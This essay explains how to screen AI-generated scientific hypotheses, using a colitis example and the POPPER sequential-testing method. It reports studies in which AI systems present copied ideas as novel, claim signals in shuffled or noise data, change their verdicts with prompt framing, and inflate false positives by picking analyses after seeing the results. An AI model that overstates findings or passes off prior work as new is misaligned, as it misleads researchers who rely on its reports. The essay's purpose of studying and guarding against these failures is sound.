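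The closest thing to a test of a result's importance is whether other people use it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. A week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he was stunned to find one of his favourite constructions in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. These are good signs that the proofs contain valuable ideas, but they come from two striking cases. Most of the other proofs are too new to know whether they will be useful, and finding out will take far longer than checking them did.

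## Which checks can be run on a proposal before much is spent on it?

A laboratory may need months to test a hypothesis properly, but a researcher can often find out in an afternoon that it isn't worth testing. So it makes sense to run the quickest checks first, and slower ones only if the proposal passes. Suppose an AI system has analysed protein levels in patients with ulcerative colitis, a disease in which inflammation of the large bowel comes and goes in flares. It proposes that "epithelial coherence collapse, gated by protein X, triggers an inflammatory phase transition".

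### Restating the claim in plain words

The quickest check is to rewrite the claim using only things that can be measured or changed. The colitis proposal becomes "when the cells lining the bowel make less of protein X, a flare follows within a few weeks". This version drops "coherence collapse" and "phase transition" without losing anything testable. If two colleagues rewrite a claim separately and produce different claims, the original was too vague to test.

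In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) advises people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot. The post lists words that often appear in mistaken breakthroughs, including "coherence", "fractal", "recursive", "quantum" and newly invented terms.

New vocabulary can also hide an old idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, examined an AI-written proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". This was a new name for a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected, and every step of the proposal matched a step in a 2023 paper. Si and colleagues had published the proposal as an example from their study of AI research ideas, and their reviewers had not noticed the match.

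This check takes about ten minutes, but it can't detect a claim that is clear but false. The evidence for it is also limited to cases like this one, with no measured success rate.

### Searching for earlier work and refutations

The next check is a search for earlier work. Plain wording helps here, because a search for "resonance graph" would not have found the 2023 paper. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, most of them from Si's system, and told them to assume that the ideas were copied. The experts judged that 18 of the 50 (36%) matched earlier methods step by step or borrowed heavily from them without credit. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50) with the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, and could not reach the others.

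Telling experts to look for copying may have made them too ready to find it, and in four cases the original authors thought the resemblance was much weaker than the experts did. The study also had no comparison with proposals written by people. But the confirmed cases show that reviewers can miss copying when they aren't looking for it.

Automatic searches missed many copies too. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies when shown the source alongside, but only 69% and 51% when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they were tried on. Newer search agents may do better, but these results give no reason to treat an empty search as proof that an idea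 is new.

A copied idea may still be true. The search is useful mainly because somebody may already have tested the idea and published the result. King recommends looking deliberately for evidence against a hypothesis, and counting several papers on the same patients as one piece of evidence. In the colitis example, the search finds two papers reporting low levels of protein X in inflamed bowels, both based on the same patients. It finds nothing about levels before a flare, so only the claim about timing seems to be new.

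### Asking a fresh model for objections

A researcher can then ask a language model for the strongest case against the claim. eggsyntax recommends a model that has never discussed the idea, with its memory and personal settings turned off, and a prompt that doesn't reveal whose idea it is. The researcher should also decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and should not take a critical answer back to the chatbot that helped develop the idea, because that chatbot may explain the criticism away.

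Experiments on framing support this advice. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents simulated monthly investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than a simple average would. In one experiment, some prompts included a sentence stating that earlier research had found a real signal, and others included one stating that forecasting was very unlikely to work. On the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported success 61% of the time with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the sceptical one. GPT-6.1 Sol reported success 59% and 19% of the time, respectively.

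The same results are a reason not to treat the fresh model's answer as a verdict. A model asked for the strongest case against an idea will produce one even if the idea is true. The prompt eggsyntax suggests is more balanced because it asks the model to consider several views of the project and give each a probability. But LLM judges are unreliable at rating new ideas, so it is safer to use the model to collect objections that people can check. For the colitis proposal, one objection it produces is that inflammation may lower protein X, in which case low levels would be a result of flares and not their cause.

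### The placebo control

Researchers can also give the AI system data with no real pattern and see how often it still produces a convincing proposal, which none of the checks above measures. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) expresses the reason for this test as a Bayes factor, which here is how often an output is convincing when the claim is true divided by how often it is convincing when the claim is false.

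Their example is software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from brain activity. Suppose a picture looks realistic 95% of the time when it really reflects the brain activity and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Realism has a Bayes factor of only 1.06. If judges had to use the picture to pick the right image out of 100, a good reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a fake one 1%, which gives a Bayes factor of 90. Sharper pictures would not change either Bayes factor much, and the same presumably applies to improving the prose of a hypothesis.

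Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tried a placebo control on 11 real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relation between columns, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times each on the real and shuffled data. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For five datasets, it leaned towards yes on the real data and answered clearly differently on the shuffled data. For another five, its average answer on the real data was no. For the last, it leaned slightly towards yes on the real data, at 56, but its answers overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data to be trusted.

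Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was poorly supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent usually answered "no", but a user who runs it only once may get an unusual answer. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

Liu's agents did worse on data without a signal. In 110 simulated datasets where returns were unpredictable, the four agents reported that they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of cases, while a standard statistical test gave a false alarm in 8%.

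A biomedical version gave more encouraging results. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* asked five models to name the shared function of a group of genes. When the genes were chosen at random, GPT-4 gave zero confidence and declined to name a function 87% of the time, though the other models were less likely to recognise random groups. The instructions told the models what to answer if they had no confidence, and this kind of permission also helped in the number series test. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (2026) warns that confidence scores obtained by prompting have limited ability to separate signal from noise, and proposes a statistical test instead.

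If a hypothesis came from the literature, the placebo could be a set of papers on unrelated subjects, or abstracts with their findings swapped. Kamitani and Shirakawa insist on running the whole procedure on any placebo. If the team normally runs the system ten times and keeps the best proposal, it has to do the same with each shuffled dataset, or it will underestimate how often chance produces an impressive proposal. Kamitani and Shirakawa also admit that a clean placebo is sometimes impossible to make. Shuffling may produce absurd records, such as pregnant men, that allow the model to detect that the data are fake.

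In the colitis example, the team shuffles the record of which patients had flares and runs the system on 20 shuffled datasets. Two immunologists, who don't know which proposal came from the real data, find 14 of the 20 placebo proposals as convincing as the one about protein X. Even if every true hypothesis came with such a convincing story, the story would have a Bayes factor of only about 1.4. The strength of the protein's link to flares is more informative, because only one of the shuffled datasets contains a protein as strongly linked to flares as protein X is in the real data.

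The placebo control does not catch proposals that explain a real pattern incorrectly. Shuffling removes the link between protein X and flares regardless of which causes the other, so a claim that reverses cause and effect can easily pass.

### A prediction that could end the project

The team needs a prediction that distinguishes between the rival explanations. If low protein X causes flares, the protein level should drop before they begin, and if inflammation lowers protein X, the level should drop afterwards. The team can measure the protein in stool samples the hospital has stored. It writes down that it will stop if samples from the month before a flare contain no less protein X than samples from the same patients in quiet months. It also checks that it has enough samples to detect a drop of the expected size, since otherwise this rule could easily end the project even if the hypothesis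 is right.

Both eggsyntax and King ask for predictions that rival theories don't make. Their other advice differs because they have different users in mind. eggsyntax's post is for one person who may have been misled and is attached to an idea, so it starts with an outside opinion and then asks for a preregistered experiment, with the prediction and planned analysis published before data collection. King's user is a machine that produces many candidates and isn't attached to any of them. It should compare each with earlier work, check it for consistency, estimate its plausibility and reject it if no observation could distinguish it from its rivals. Both also consider cost and importance. King uses them to choose among candidates, while eggsyntax advises shrinking a hypothesis that is too expensive to test and adding one sentence on why the result matters. Neither list includes a placebo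 control.

In a comment on eggsyntax's post, Charlie Steiner objected that science doesn't always require a hypothesis or an experiment, since it also includes building instruments and explaining existing results. Steiner would rather ask whether the person knows the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to others. The reply was that people who have been misled would assume any exception applied to them. Steiner is right about science in general, but anyone who wants a laboratory to run an experiment needs to say what the experiment could show.

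AI systems may need help with this step. *DISCERN* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents on checking data, verifying analyses, and proposing and revising hypotheses under criticism. Agents got perfect scores in 61% of the evaluations on checking data, 34% of those on verifying analyses and 0.6% of those on hypotheses. The decline suggests that agents are much better at catching bad data than at revising a hypothesis, though a perfect score is a strict standard. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI discoveries, gives credit both for testing a rival mechanism with predictions that distinguish it from the proposed one and for running a control that contains no signal.

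Stating the standard of proof in advance can make a large difference. Liu added one sentence to the agents' instructions, telling them to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried.

| Agent | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with it | Weak real signals found without the rule | Found with it |
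|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

For Opus, the rule was clearly worthwhile if avoiding false alarms is important. It raised the Bayes factor of a reported success from about 2 to about 15. With the rule, Sol also stopped giving false alarms, but it missed nearly all of the real signals.

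### Testing on data the system has not seen

A prediction is a fair test only if the data could not have shaped it. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment in which eleven language models analysed trials of a treatment that had no effect. Each model tried ten analyses, seeing the result of each, and then reported whether the treatment worked. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was between 9.6% and 12.5%, depending on the model. When the models had to choose each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%. The difference came from when the analysis was chosen, because picking the most significant of those same analyses afterwards, on the complete data, raised the rate again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

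The colitis team gets its new samples from another hospital so that they don't share faults, such as bad storage, with the old ones. Even a good result would not replace an experiment, so the team plans to follow it with one in the laboratory. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents which only analyse existing data have no direct access to experiments and can produce publishable claims faster than anyone can verify them.

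### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, automated much of this testing in a system called POPPER. It combines several tests of one hypothesis while limiting the chance of a false positive:

1. An AI agent works out something that the data should show if the hypothesis is true. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves.
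2. Another model rates how relevant the proposed test is, and the system discards weak ones.
3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that is large when the evidence against "no effect" is strong and that averages at most 1 if there really is no effect.
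5. It multiplies the e-values from all the tests so far. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false positive rate, it accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, until it reaches a fixed maximum.

The conversion uses this formula, in which κ is a number between 0 and 1:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ = ½ this becomes 1 ÷ (2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. Huang and colleagues use the example hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal. Their published products of e-values match κ = ½ if the third test, which gave no p-value, counts as an e-value of 0.5.

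| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70 more active in tissues where the pathway's genes are more active? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

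With α at 10%, the threshold is 10, so the system accepts the hypothesis after the fourth test. False positives are limited for the same reason that someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. If there is no effect, each test is at best a fair bet, so the product has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. The system can therefore use the results after each test to decide whether to go on, which would raise the false positive rate if it used ordinary p-values.

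Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a target false positive rate of 10%. The measured rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and the system accepted 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, a traditional way of combining p-values, gave false positives 17% to 31% of the time. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on 18 of the problems but took almost ten times as long, though that is too few problems for a close comparison.

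The mathematical guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, the false positive rate on the two biomedical sets rose to 34% and 30%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate reached 78% on one set. Of 128 failures, 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value and 17% involved a test that did not follow from the hypothesis. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined statistical tests.

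The measured error rates probably leave out an important kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of their data, which removes every correlation, including the misleading ones that are common in real data. For example, ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active mainly in certain immune cells, so tissues with more of these cells will have more of both, even if neither affects the other. The second test in the table would then wrongly count as evidence for regulation.

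Karl Popper recommended trying to refute the hypothesis itself, but the system named after him tries to refute the claim that there is *no* effect. If it fails, it runs out of tests without rejecting the hypothesis, so a team still needs to name a result that would end the project. Huang and colleagues warn that if every hypothesis given to the system is false, every one it accepts will be false too. For a batch of 100 hypotheses, a team could divide α by 100, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 1,000.

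The colitis team applies the same method to two tests planned in advance. In the first, protein X is lower in the other hospital's samples in the month before a flare, with a p-value of 0.03 and an e-value of 2.9. In the second, people with a genetic variant that reduces protein X have more flares, with a p-value of 0.01 and an e-value of 5. The product of the e-values is 14.4, which passes the threshold. The second test is more convincing because inflammation might lower protein X weeks before a patient notices a flare, but it can't change the genes a person was born with. If one in fifty such proposals is true, and the product is treated as a Bayes factor, the hypothesis now has about a 23% chance of being right. That is enough to justify a laboratory experiment, but not to announce a cause of colitis.

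### Keeping some room for implausible ideas

A laboratory that applied all these checks strictly would lose some good ideas. King recommends a portfolio that contains both likely, modest hypotheses and unlikely ones that would matter a great deal if true. Liu's results show how many real signals a strict filter can miss. If ten of 100 datasets contained a weak real signal, Sol would report about 24 signals without the 5% rule, six of them real, and fewer than one on average with it. Eighteen false alarms may be too many if a follow-up test is expensive, but the looser filter is much better if the test takes an hour.

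This is a reason to reserve a share of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for proposals that experts or models rate as implausible but that are cheap to test. These proposals should be exempt only from judgements of plausibility. A proposal that nobody can restate clearly, or that no result would count against, isn't worth testing even if the test is cheap. The standard for accepting a result should be at least as strict as for other proposals, and probably stricter, because implausible ideas are less likely to be true to begin with.

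Testing a random sample of the rejected proposals would also help a laboratory estimate how many good ideas its filter rejects. If it tests 20 of them with a reliable test and none succeeds, it can be fairly confident that less than about 14% of the rejects are true. If it tests 60 and none succeeds, the limit drops to about 5%. If several succeed, the laboratory has made some discoveries and found a fault in its filter.

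The number of implausible ideas a laboratory can try depends largely on how much staff time each test takes. If every test takes a technician a month, the laboratory can try very few and should choose those whose success would matter most.
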